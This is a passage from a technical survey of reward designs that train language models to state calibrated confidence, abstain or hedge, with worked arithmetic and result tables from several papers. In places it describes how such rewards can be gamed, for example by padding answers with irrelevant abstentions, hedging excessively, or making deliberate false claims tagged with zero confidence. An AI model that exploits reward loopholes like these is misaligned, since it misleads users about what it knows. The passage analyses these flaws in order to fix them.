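Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the best choice for a single question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the scores this way to keep them between −1 and 1. A correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Under this scoring, a reward of r for abstaining corresponds to a threshold of (1 + r)/2. This is useful because many experimenters choose r without mentioning a threshold.

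The rescaled version should not be summed over claims. At a threshold of 0.75, it gives 0.5 for every "I don't know", so a model could raise its total by listing irrelevant things it doesn't know, such as a person's shoe size. A claim-level reward has to give 0 for abstaining.

### From thresholds to a stated confidence

Users differ in how much risk they will accept, so Wu and colleagues, mainly at ByteDance's research group Seed, wanted one model that could work at any threshold t. They first put t and the scoring rule in the prompt, and drew a new t between 0 and 1 for each training example. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on competition mathematics.

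This failed. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. Even at t = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty, it refused too much and was often less accurate than a model trained only on correctness. At t = 1, it still gave some wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise that a constantly changing threshold adds to training.

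Standard GRPO may have made things worse. It divides each group's reward differences by their standard deviation. In a group with only two kinds of outcome, this cancels the size of the gap between their rewards. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, for example, the size of the penalty has no effect, and the update is the same at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The threshold therefore affects the update only when a group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions together.

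In their second approach, the model states a confidence c with its answer, and the program applies a threshold t, withholding the answer if c is below t. The reward is the average score over all thresholds. If all thresholds are equally likely, this average is z − (c − z)², as it was for single claims. This is the correctness z plus one Brier term, −(c − z)².

Other mixtures of thresholds give other proper scores. Wu and colleagues also tried one that puts most of the weight near 0 and 1, to emphasize users who want any guess and users who want near-certainty. This produces a log-type reward equal to Tan and colleagues' safely weighted log score plus a constant, when both use the same limits on confidence. The two agree because, at any single threshold, raising the chance of being correct never lowers the best expected score, so no average over thresholds can make deliberate failure advantageous.

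The stated confidence worked much better than the threshold in the prompt. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Brier-type reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
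| Log-type reward | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |

For comparison, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems with a calibration error of 0.16, but its AUROC was only 0.71. The last row replaces the confidence stated in the text with the output of the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether users could rely on the thresholds. At threshold t, the share of correct answers should be at least t among those shown and below t among those withheld. The Brier-type model and the critic nearly passed both tests.

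Wu and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The Brier-type reward lowered calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. The critic did worse, with an error of 0.67. They describe the result as comparable to some frontier models of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 0.45. But the small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence averaged about 50%. A user with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would still have seen many wrong answers.

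### Paying for "I don't know"

Two other groups kept a single threshold and scored abstention directly. Both used short answers, where one question allows one abstention at most.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 0.5. The paper compares this with a binary reward that gives −1 to both errors and abstentions. When a GRPO group contains only errors and abstentions, the binary reward scores them all the same and provides no learning signal, while the three-way reward scores abstentions higher. When a group contains correct answers and abstentions, both rewards score the correct answers higher. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering from memory.

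| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward led to about six fewer correct answers and about 43 fewer errors per hundred questions. The model did not learn the threshold perfectly. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, it answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly, so only about a third of its answers were right, and it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

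Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The second column gives the threshold each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
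|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

The thresholds explain most of this pattern. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.25 abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. A model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining as the threshold passed its average accuracy. Granite, which got 47% right before training, came close to this. Qwen started at 67.5%, and at the highest threshold about 82% of its remaining answers were correct, so it was somewhat able to identify questions it would get wrong. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could account for differences of several points.

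On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Jha and colleagues got abstentions by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then training it with a reward of −0.5. The model then abstained on 39% of the problems. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, errors fell from 34% to 26%, but correct answers fell from 66% to 35%. The model lost 31 correct answers per 100 problems to avoid 8 errors, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

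### When a hedge pays

Neither group gave credit for a hedge. To see how such credit would work, suppose a reward with these payoffs for each claim in a long answer:

| Choice | If correct | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | +1 | −3 | 4p − 3 |
| Hedge | +0.5 | −0.5 | p − 0.5 |
| Omit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedging beats omitting when p is above 0.5. Asserting beats hedging when 4p − 3 exceeds p − 0.5, that is, when p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Between these values the hedge is the best choice. For Marsh, the averages are:

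| Claim | p | Assert | Hedge | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Assert |
| Born in Scotland | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Assert |
| Studied at Edinburgh | 0.7 | −0.20 | 0.20 | Hedge |
| Born in 1931 | 0.4 | −1.40 | −0.10 | Omit |
| Won the medal | 0.1 | −2.60 | −0.40 | Omit |

Without the option of hedging, the best biography would leave out the claim about Edinburgh, because the rewards in the assertion row match those for a confidence threshold of 0.75, and this claim falls below it. Hedging lets the biography include the claim with a warning, which raises the expected total reward from 1.4 to 1.6.

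Not every set of payoffs leaves room for a hedge. Let an assertion earn a if correct and −b if wrong, and let a hedge earn h if correct and −k if wrong, with smaller stakes on both sides. Hedging beats omitting above k/(h + k). Asserting beats hedging above (b − k)/(a − h + b − k). The first cut-off is below the second exactly when

k/h < b/a

Hedging is the best choice at some confidence levels only if the ratio of the penalty for being wrong to the credit for being right is smaller for a hedge than for an assertion. In the example, the ratios are 1 for a hedge and 3 for an assertion. If the penalty for a wrong assertion were only 1, both ratios would be 1 and hedging would never be the best choice. The model would assert claims when its confidence was above 0.5 and omit them when it was below, even though a wrong hedge would still have a smaller penalty than a wrong assertion.

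The payoffs can also be described using two hypothetical readers. The tolerant reader wants to see claims with at least an even chance of being correct, and the strict reader wants at least a 5/6 chance. A hedged claim counts only for the tolerant reader and earns z − 1/2. An assertion counts for both and earns a further 3(z − 5/6) from the strict reader, so its total is +1 if the claim is correct and −3 if it is wrong. The hedging payoffs are therefore a threshold reward with two thresholds, and the Brier-type reward is the same kind of reward with infinitely many. A designer can choose the two thresholds and the weight given to each reader, then calculate the payoffs.

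Wrong hedges need a penalty, even though the model warned the reader. Without one, a hedge earns 0.5p on average, which is positive for every claim with any chance of being true. "She may have won the Linnean Medal" adds 0.05, and forty such guesses add 2, more than the total reward for the best honest biography. Removing the penalty suits a reader whose threshold is 0 and who wants every rumor. Too much credit for correct hedges would make the model hedge claims it should assert. If a correct hedge earned 1, like a correct assertion, the model would hedge even the claim that Marsh was a botanist, because asserting it would add risk without adding reward.

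The reward z − (c − z)² pays for weak guesses for the same reason, because its average includes thresholds close to 0. Starting the average at a floor t₀ removes them. A claim with confidence above the floor then earns

2z(c − t₀) − (c² − t₀²)

and a claim below it earns 0. At honest confidence this averages (p − t₀)² above the floor. With a floor of 0.5, the botanist claim is worth 0.20, the Scotland claim 0.16, the Edinburgh claim 0.04 and the other two nothing. Listing five possible birth years no longer earns anything. The price is that the reward doesn't train confidences below the floor, since a claim marked 0.1 and one marked 0.4 both score 0.

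### Graded verdicts in training

In a 2023 talk on truthfulness, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that reinforcement learning should teach a model when to hedge. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt but not when, because the people who write the examples don't know what the model knows. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but it didn't usefully measure how much better that answer was. A model needs that measure to learn when to hedge rather than assert. Schulman also pointed out that long answers usually mix right and wrong information.

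Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, built a graded reward for individual claims. In their method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), the model being trained also extracts the claims from its own answer, compares them with Wikipedia passages and gives each one of five verdicts. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle the matter. They chose separate values for two models:

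| Model | Correct | Correct, with a hedge | Vague | Wrong, with a hedge | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.35 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.2 |

The model also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a number g. For Qwen, g runs from −0.2 for an irrelevant claim to 1.25 for one that answers the question. The truthfulness reward is the value in the table times the absolute value of g, so errors about important matters receive larger penalties. There is a second reward for each sentence, equal to 1.2 × log(1 + the sum of g over its claims), with a lower limit on the sum. This second reward is meant to stop the model from refusing or giving very brief answers.

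By the condition above, the truthfulness values alone never favor a hedge. For Qwen, the ratio of penalty to credit is about 4.3 for a hedge and 3.8 for an assertion. For Llama, the ratios are 20 and 11. In Qwen's case, a hedge beats omission only if the claim is at least 81% likely to be true, but asserting beats hedging at any likelihood above 67%.

The informativeness reward changes this because including a claim increases it whether or not the claim is true. If the logarithm is natural, an important claim (g = 1) in a sentence of its own adds 0.83. Assuming the model rates a hedged claim as equally informative, hedging is then the best choice for Qwen when p is between 0.36 and 0.67, and for Llama when p is between 0.56 and 0.67. A second claim of equal importance in the same sentence adds only 0.49, which shrinks Qwen's range to between 0.55 and 0.67 and eliminates Llama's. So whether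 the model should hedge about Edinburgh or leave it out can depend on what else is in the sentence, which is probably not what a designer would want.

Training may not have used the hedged verdicts. The checking prompt printed in the paper offers only "Correct", "Vague" and "Wrong", and its worked example marks a sentence containing "likely" as correct. If training used that prompt as printed, hedging a claim did not change its truthfulness reward, which was still the full credit or the full penalty.

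Wen and colleagues trained with PPO on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and attached each truthfulness reward to the last token of its claim. They then tested the models on other questions and on biographies, with a larger model as the checker. The biography results were:

| Model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Requests answered | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% | 46.7% |
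| With RLFH | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 12.5 | 84% | 48.7% |
| With RLFH | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% | 55.8% |

Both models made fewer errors and refused more often. Placing the reward on individual claims helped. For Llama, precision averaged over three test sets rose from 63.9% to 64.7% with one total reward per answer, to 66.9% with one per sentence and to 68.6% with one per claim. However, FActScore gives no credit for hedging, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models learned to express doubt or only to leave doubtful claims out.

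### Limiting the number of hedges

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats hedging mainly as a way to cheat. It trains a model to write long image captions, and a judge compares each caption with a reference caption and checks the differences against the image. The judge counts "possibly red" as an error if the image clearly shows red, but accepts the hedge if the image is unclear.

A second rule penalizes excess hedging using only the caption's text. A program counts phrases from a list that includes "possibly", "appears" and "approximately", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1) for each one beyond that. One excess hedge lowers the reward by about 10%, and five lower it by about 39%.

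In a test on 160 images, this rule cut the rate of such phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, just below the free allowance of about 1.1. The captions barely changed otherwise, and there is little sign that they became more accurate. Invented details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, while omissions of important details rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a separate set of 3,000 images, the gap in errors between the model's captions and the reference captions widened slightly, from 0.52 to 0.68.

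This multiplicative penalty would suit a biography poorly. The captioning model can look at the picture again, while a model writing about Marsh from memory may have good reason to doubt several claims. Five honest hedges in a 90-word biography would reduce the reward by a third. Multiplication also works only if rewards are never negative, as in *ClaimDiff-RL*. Otherwise, extra hedges could raise the reward by moving a negative total closer to zero. The penalty for a wrong hedge in the payoffs above discourages unjustified hedging without counting words.

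### Scoring hedges by what readers make of them

All these schemes need a program to decide what counts as a hedge. They also treat "probably" and "just possibly" alike, unless the designer gives each phrase a number. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring the forecasts a reader makes after reading the answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates long answers that contain confidence statements, some in numbers ("I estimate a 30% chance") and some in words ("I am certain"). In the second, the model writes a passage, and a simulated reader, itself a language model, uses the passage to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. A proper scoring rule compares these probabilities with the true answer to compute the passage's reward. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way. In tests,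 simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from its answers than from those of models trained for factuality, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies.

This reward scores assertions, hedges and omissions by the same rule. Suppose a question asks whether Marsh studied at Edinburgh, and the reward is the negative Brier score of the reader's forecast f. If the probability p that she did is 0.7, the average reward is −(f − 0.7)² − 0.21. A flat assertion that the reader fully believes earns −0.30, and a hedge that the reader takes to mean 70% earns −0.21. If the passage doesn't mention her education, the reader might give Edinburgh a 10% chance, which earns −0.57. For the medal, where p = 0.1, leaving the claim out can be better than hedging it. Without any mention of the medal, the reader might give it a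 1% chance, which earns −0.10, while "she possibly won it", taken to mean 30%, earns −0.13. Padding doesn't raise the reward unless it helps the reader with a question someone asks.

The weak point is the reader. People attach different probabilities to the same phrase, and the disagreement itself lowers the reward. If readers' forecasts have mean m and variance v, the average Brier reward is

−(m − p)² − v − p(1 − p)

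In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe such a spread of readings for each hedged statement with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. One parameter, m, is the average reading, and another, κ, is how closely readers agree. The variance is m(1 − m)/(κ + 1). If "probably" has a mean of 0.7 and κ is 6, the variance is 0.03, so a perfectly chosen "probably" gets a reward of −0.24 for the Edinburgh claim instead of −0.21. The reward would fall by the same amount if a reader took a 70% claim to be about 87% likely. Stating "70%" avoids most of the disagreement, although Yeh and colleagues note that people reason poorly with numerical probabilities.

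Yeh and colleagues' own method revises answers after they are written and uses no training reward. It estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate using past accuracy, picks hedges from a list that readers take to mean roughly the adjusted confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. On three sets of questions, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. Yeh and colleagues used language models as the readers when they built the list, so it may not match how people interpret the hedges.

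A model's own use of hedges could also be inconsistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence, they estimated the model's confidence as the share of further sampled answers that didn't contradict it. They averaged this figure over the sentences where a model used a given hedge, such as "I think". If the average for "I think" is about 60% on every dataset, readers could learn what the phrase means for that model, even if people use it differently.

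They found that the meanings drifted. The table's first two columns of figures give the average error in predicting the confidence of new sentences from a hedge's usual confidence. The last two show how well the hedges kept their order from one dataset to another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Order kept | Order kept, hedged sentences only |
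|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Among larger proprietary models, GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on other datasets. In most models, the same hedge, such as "probably", went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. Much of the apparent order came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. The hedges themselves covered a narrow range of confidence, and their order often changed.

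These models were not trained the way Band and colleagues propose, so the drift is a reason for caution about the models such training would start from, but it does not refute the method. Training on a reader's forecasts could make the words' meanings steadier, at least on the kinds of questions used in training. A separate test would be needed to show whether "probably" keeps its meaning on a new subject, with the drift in Liu and Cohan's results as the baseline. Agreement among samples is also only a proxy for accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

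A designer may not need many levels of doubt. Under the example payoffs, one hedge covers every claim with p between 0.5 and 0.83. If such claims are spread evenly over that range and readers take the hedge to mean 67%, the loss of detail raises their Brier score by less than 0.01. In the Edinburgh example, disagreement about the meaning of "probably" raised it by 0.03. One hedge with an agreed meaning could therefore serve readers better than five finer ones that readers interpret differently, and it relies on the distinction models already make most consistently.

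## Getting the reward to the right words

A reward that favors honest confidence on average can still train a model badly if the updates credit the wrong words. GRPO is prone to this because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that the advantage is the same for every token whenever the reward is given only at the end of the answer.

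Suppose GRPO samples four biographies of Elena Marsh, each with ten claims, and the reward is the sum of z − 0.6 over the claims. One biography has nine true claims and a false birth year, so it earns 3. The other three have seven true claims each and earn 1. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the best biography has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. The update therefore reinforces the false birth year as strongly as the nine true claims, and it makes the 21 true claims in the other biographies less likely.

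These mistakes average out over many samples, but slowly. If ten claims are independent and equally likely to be correct, the verdict on any one of them has a correlation of only 0.32 with the total. With 35 claims, about the number in each ChatGPT biography in *FActScore*, the correlation is 0.17.

### Why confidence gets the weakest signal

This is a bigger problem for stated confidence than for content. Suppose a biography has ten independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being correct, and the reward is the sum of z − (c − z)² over the claims. A model that states 0.9 for every claim instead of 0.7 loses 0.4 per biography on average, while luck in how many claims turn out true moves the reward by about 2 in either direction. We would have to compare about 270 biographies of each kind for the loss to be twice its standard error.

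If the model exaggerates only its confidence in the Edinburgh claim, the loss shrinks to 0.04 while the noise stays almost the same, and the comparison takes about 21,000 biographies of each kind. If the Edinburgh claim were the whole answer, the comparison would take about 2,700. A single reward for a long answer can therefore train a model to lower all its confidences together much more easily than it can train the model to tell which claims should get low confidence. Lowering them together can improve ECE and the Brier score, but AUROC improves only if the model learns to rank the claims.

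Comparing two answers that make exactly the same claims removes this noise, because any difference in reward then comes from the confidences attached to those claims. Much of the research on long answers tries to make this comparison, or to apply each part of the reward only to the words it scores.

### A number after every sentence

In LoVeC (Long-form Verbalized Confidence), Zhang and colleagues have the model end each sentence with a confidence tag from 0 to 10. They tag sentences rather than claims because this avoids needing a second model to extract claims, and because readers can easily interpret a number attached to a sentence.

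A fact-checking model rates each sentence from 0 to 10 against collected evidence. With the tag and the rating both divided by ten, giving c and f, the reward is proportional to the average over sentences of

1 + [f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)] / R

where R is a constant that sets the scale. For any sentence the best tag is the rating the model expects. The price of working with sentences is some ambiguity, since a 5 can mean that the whole sentence is a coin toss or that half of it is certainly wrong.

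The GRPO version adds smaller terms to protect the quality of the writing. The paper gives informativeness as an example, but its printed reward code has no such term. The code does include a bonus of up to 1.5 points for a high rating and a penalty of 30 for a missing or invalid tag, while the confidence score runs from about −32 to +32. The code also raises the rescaled log score to the power 1.5 to exaggerate the difference between good and bad tags, which makes the score not quite proper. If a sentence has a 70% chance of being entirely true, the best confidence to report becomes 0.72, though 7 is still the best whole-number tag.

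A bonus of 1.5 is too small to remove the incentive for deliberate errors. Under the printed formula, a certainly false sentence given a confidence of 0 earns 31.6, and an honest sentence needs about a 95% chance of being true to earn as much. Llama-3-8B did not learn to make such errors, probably because training made only one pass over the data and penalized drift from the original model. Its average factuality was 0.73 after GRPO and 0.72 before any training, and its answers stayed at about 130 words.

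Both versions begin with imitation training to teach the format. The DPO version then learns from pairs with identical text and different tags, so differences in content add no noise. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on biographies, which were not used in training. LUQ, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, samples several answers and measures how well they agree. The calibration error is a version of ECE for graded labels, and the last column is the rank correlation between confidence and the checker's rating.

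| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Imitation only | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.59 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.67 |

Both versions clearly beat imitation and LUQ. They are also about twenty times faster than LUQ, because the model writes its tags along with the answer and needs no extra samples.

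The comparison between GRPO and DPO is uneven because GPT-4o rated the sentences for DPO, while a frozen copy of Llama rated them for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a model with DPO on Llama's ratings. Compared with that model on held-out questions from the training collection, GRPO had a better Brier score (0.060 against 0.071) and rank correlation (0.63 against 0.60), but DPO had a slightly lower calibration error. So GRPO can train a model to express useful confidence in long answers, at least when nearly all of the reward is about confidence.

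### Training confidence and facts in separate stages

Liu and Wang viewed GRPO less favorably. In their method, CURE, the model reasons and then lists its claims with confidences, and a separate prompt turns the list into readable prose.

The first stage teaches this format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is trained to imitate about 3,000 examples in which a larger Llama model has corrected the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, near 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. A round of GRPO then rewards the model for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning. This round is meant to prevent faulty outputs such as one that answered a question about the fastest heavy metal song by claiming that some well-known band probably recorded it.

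CURE's second stage trains confidence with DPO. It samples four answers to a prompt and uses the one with the worst Brier score as the rejected answer. To make the preferred answer, the larger model rewrites that answer's confidences and the reasoning behind them to match the verdicts, leaving the claims unchanged. The confidences in CURE's rejected answers therefore come from the model itself, while LoVeC uses random numbers.

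In the third stage, GRPO trains the model's factual claims, using the sum of z − ε as the reward. The advantage applies only to the tokens that state the claims, not to the confidence numbers or the reasoning about them, so the reward for true claims can't directly push the model towards certainty. It could still do so indirectly, since the same weights produce the claims and the confidence numbers. In this stage, AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.667 on FactBench, a set of questions chosen because they tend to provoke errors, but fell from 0.688 to 0.676 on biographies.

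### Joint and staged training on FactBench

Liu and Wang also tried to train everything at once, using GRPO with a reward that added a Brier term to the correctness term. This is the sum that also rewards padding. The table starts from the end of the first stage. "Group" is the number of answers GRPO sampled for each prompt.

| Training after the first stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
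|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint GRPO, group of 4 | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint GRPO, group of 8 | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint GRPO, group of 16 | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Confidence only, GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Confidence only, DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then GRPO for facts | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

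Joint training improved accuracy almost as much as the staged method did but hardly changed the ranking of claims. Because most claims were correct, high confidence was rarely penalized much, and about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9. Liu and Wang found that the calibration part of the reward rose and fell with the factuality part. This is because, if the model states a confidence of 1 for every claim, the calibration term 1 − (c − z)² equals z and rewards correctness a second time.

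Quadrupling the group size raised AUROC by only 0.012. A finding by Mishra and colleagues may help explain why. They found that each GRPO update to a 4-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics moved the weights in about two main directions, whether the group had two answers or eight. Extra answers made those directions more accurate but did not add new ones.

The row for GRPO on confidence alone fits the earlier arithmetic well. ECE fell from 0.157 to 0.136, while AUROC did not change. The model's overall confidence became better calibrated, but the model did not get better at telling which claims were doubtful.

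The main evidence for staging is AUROC. The joint runs with groups of eight and sixteen both have better Brier scores (0.181 and 0.192) than the staged method (0.195). Liu and Wang have good reason to put more weight on AUROC, but 0.667 is still modest, since it means a correct claim outranks an incorrect one two times out of three. CURE's confidence scores are more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same claims, a model that gave every claim a confidence of 0.84 would have a Brier score of about 0.13, better than any row in the table.

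On biographies, the ranking did not improve. The probabilities that the untrained model assigns to its own words had an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.676 for the confidences that CURE's model states. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's good calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence combined with low accuracy, but that can't explain its AUROC, which depends only on how the confidences are ordered.

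The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. In the DPO stage, both answers in a pair make the same claims, so the training does not directly reward truer claims. Yet accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.5% on FactBench and from 49.2% to 64.7% on biographies. This is likely because Liu and Wang's settings filter out every claim with a confidence below 0.8 when the model answers. Better confidence scores then raise accuracy because the filter removes more of the false claims. The same filter would remove very little from a joint model that gives 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. The staged method's half-point advantage in accuracy (84.4% against 83.9%) may therefore come from leaving out claims rather than from better knowledge.

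### Choosing the cut-off after training

Unlike joint training, the filter lets developers trade recall for accuracy without training another model. Liu and Wang trained models with ε from 0 to 1 and applied cut-offs (τ) from 0 to 0.8 to each. They plotted average accuracy on three test sets against recall on FactRBench, a fourth set that lists the facts a good answer should contain. Each value of ε gives a curve, and raising τ moves along it towards higher accuracy and lower recall. A developer could use the same model with a high cut-off for medical questions and a low one for casual biographies.

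The curve for ε = 0.6 was the best overall. If the model always stated p as its confidence, a model trained with no penalty per claim and then filtered at 0.6 would keep the same claims as one trained with ε = 0.6, provided both had the same knowledge. The choice of ε would then matter little to anyone who planned to filter. The advantage of ε = 0.6 therefore suggests either that the model was too confident in many false claims or that the penalty also taught it to write better claims.

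### Giving each sentence or word its own credit

CURE keeps the advantage off the confidence numbers but still applies one advantage to all the claims, so a false birth year can still be reinforced when it appears with nine true facts. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, address this problem for reasoning models that answer questions from supplied evidence. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, contradicts it or does neither. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole answer as usual. FSPO then sets its sign to positive for supported sentences and negative for contradicted ones, and leaves it unchanged for the rest.

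In the four biographies, with one claim per sentence, this would give the false birth year −1.73 and the nine true facts around it +1.73. The true sentences in the weaker biographies would get +0.58 instead of −0.58. The signs are now right, but the sizes still depend on the whole answer, so a false date in the best biography gets three times the penalty of a false date in the others. An exactly average answer has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. One wrong detail in a sentence also makes the credit negative for every true word in that sentence.

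Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, apply the reward to individual words. In their tests on financial questions, wrong tokens made up 2.8% of an answer on average, but 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one error. An evaluator model extracts the claims, checks them against the source documents and marks the smallest piece of text that makes a claim wrong. If an answer says revenue fell by 11.4% and only the figure is wrong, the evaluator marks only "11.4%".

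Each wrong token then gets an advantage of −1, and each token in a supported claim gets N₋/N₊, where N₋ and N₊ are the numbers of wrong and supported tokens in the answer. All other tokens get 0. If a biography has 4 wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, and the advantages add up to zero. In an answer with no errors, every token gets 0, so adding safe facts gains nothing.

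The table compares three ways of assigning credit on Qwen3-8B. In the GRPO row, the reward for the whole answer is the share of its claims that are correct. "Faithful" is the share of answers with no unsupported claim. "Informative" measures whether an answer keeps enough of the information in the untrained model's answer. RAGTruth contains tasks based on supplied documents, and FinLLM-Eval contains the financial questions.

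| Method | RAGTruth: faithful | RAGTruth: informative | FinLLM-Eval: faithful | FinLLM-Eval: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.4% | – | 34.6% | – |
| GRPO | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

FSPO was much less faithful than plain GRPO, so finer verdicts do not always help. BALTO was the most faithful, but it lost a good deal of information. Li, Guo and colleagues multiply faithfulness by informativeness to get an overall score, counting the untrained model as fully informative. BALTO beats every other trained model on that score, but with the smaller Qwen3-4B it scores 37.3 on the financial questions, well below the untrained model's 57.1.

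Some of the lost detail may come from the formula itself. A doubtful claim gains N₋/N₊ per token if it is right and loses 1 per wrong token if it is wrong. On average, it scores higher than neutral wording only when its chance of being correct is above N₊/(N₊ + N₋), which is 95% in the biography with 4 wrong tokens. A reward for plain precision has roughly the same cut-off. Precise credit makes the training signal cleaner, but the designer must still decide how heavily to penalize errors.

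In further tests on the financial questions, the way credit was assigned had a large effect. Penalizing whole claims instead of only the wrong words lowered faithfulness from 92.5% to 82.4% and informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8%. Removing the positive credit lowered both further, to 78.2% and 36.1%. A fixed credit of +1 for every supported token, similar to the fixed rewards in RLFH, raised informativeness to 77.4% but lowered faithfulness to 49.6%.

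Neither BALTO nor FSPO scores stated confidence, and both check answers against documents given to the model. The same idea would extend to confidence by giving each confidence number only the score of its own claim. In the ten-claim biography, this would remove the noise that the other nine claims add to each number's reward.

### Separating the answer from its confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tests a version of this idea for answers with a single confidence. In its method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence as a number. DCPO uses GRPO to compute one advantage from correctness, which it applies only to the solution, and another from the confidence score, which it applies only to the number.

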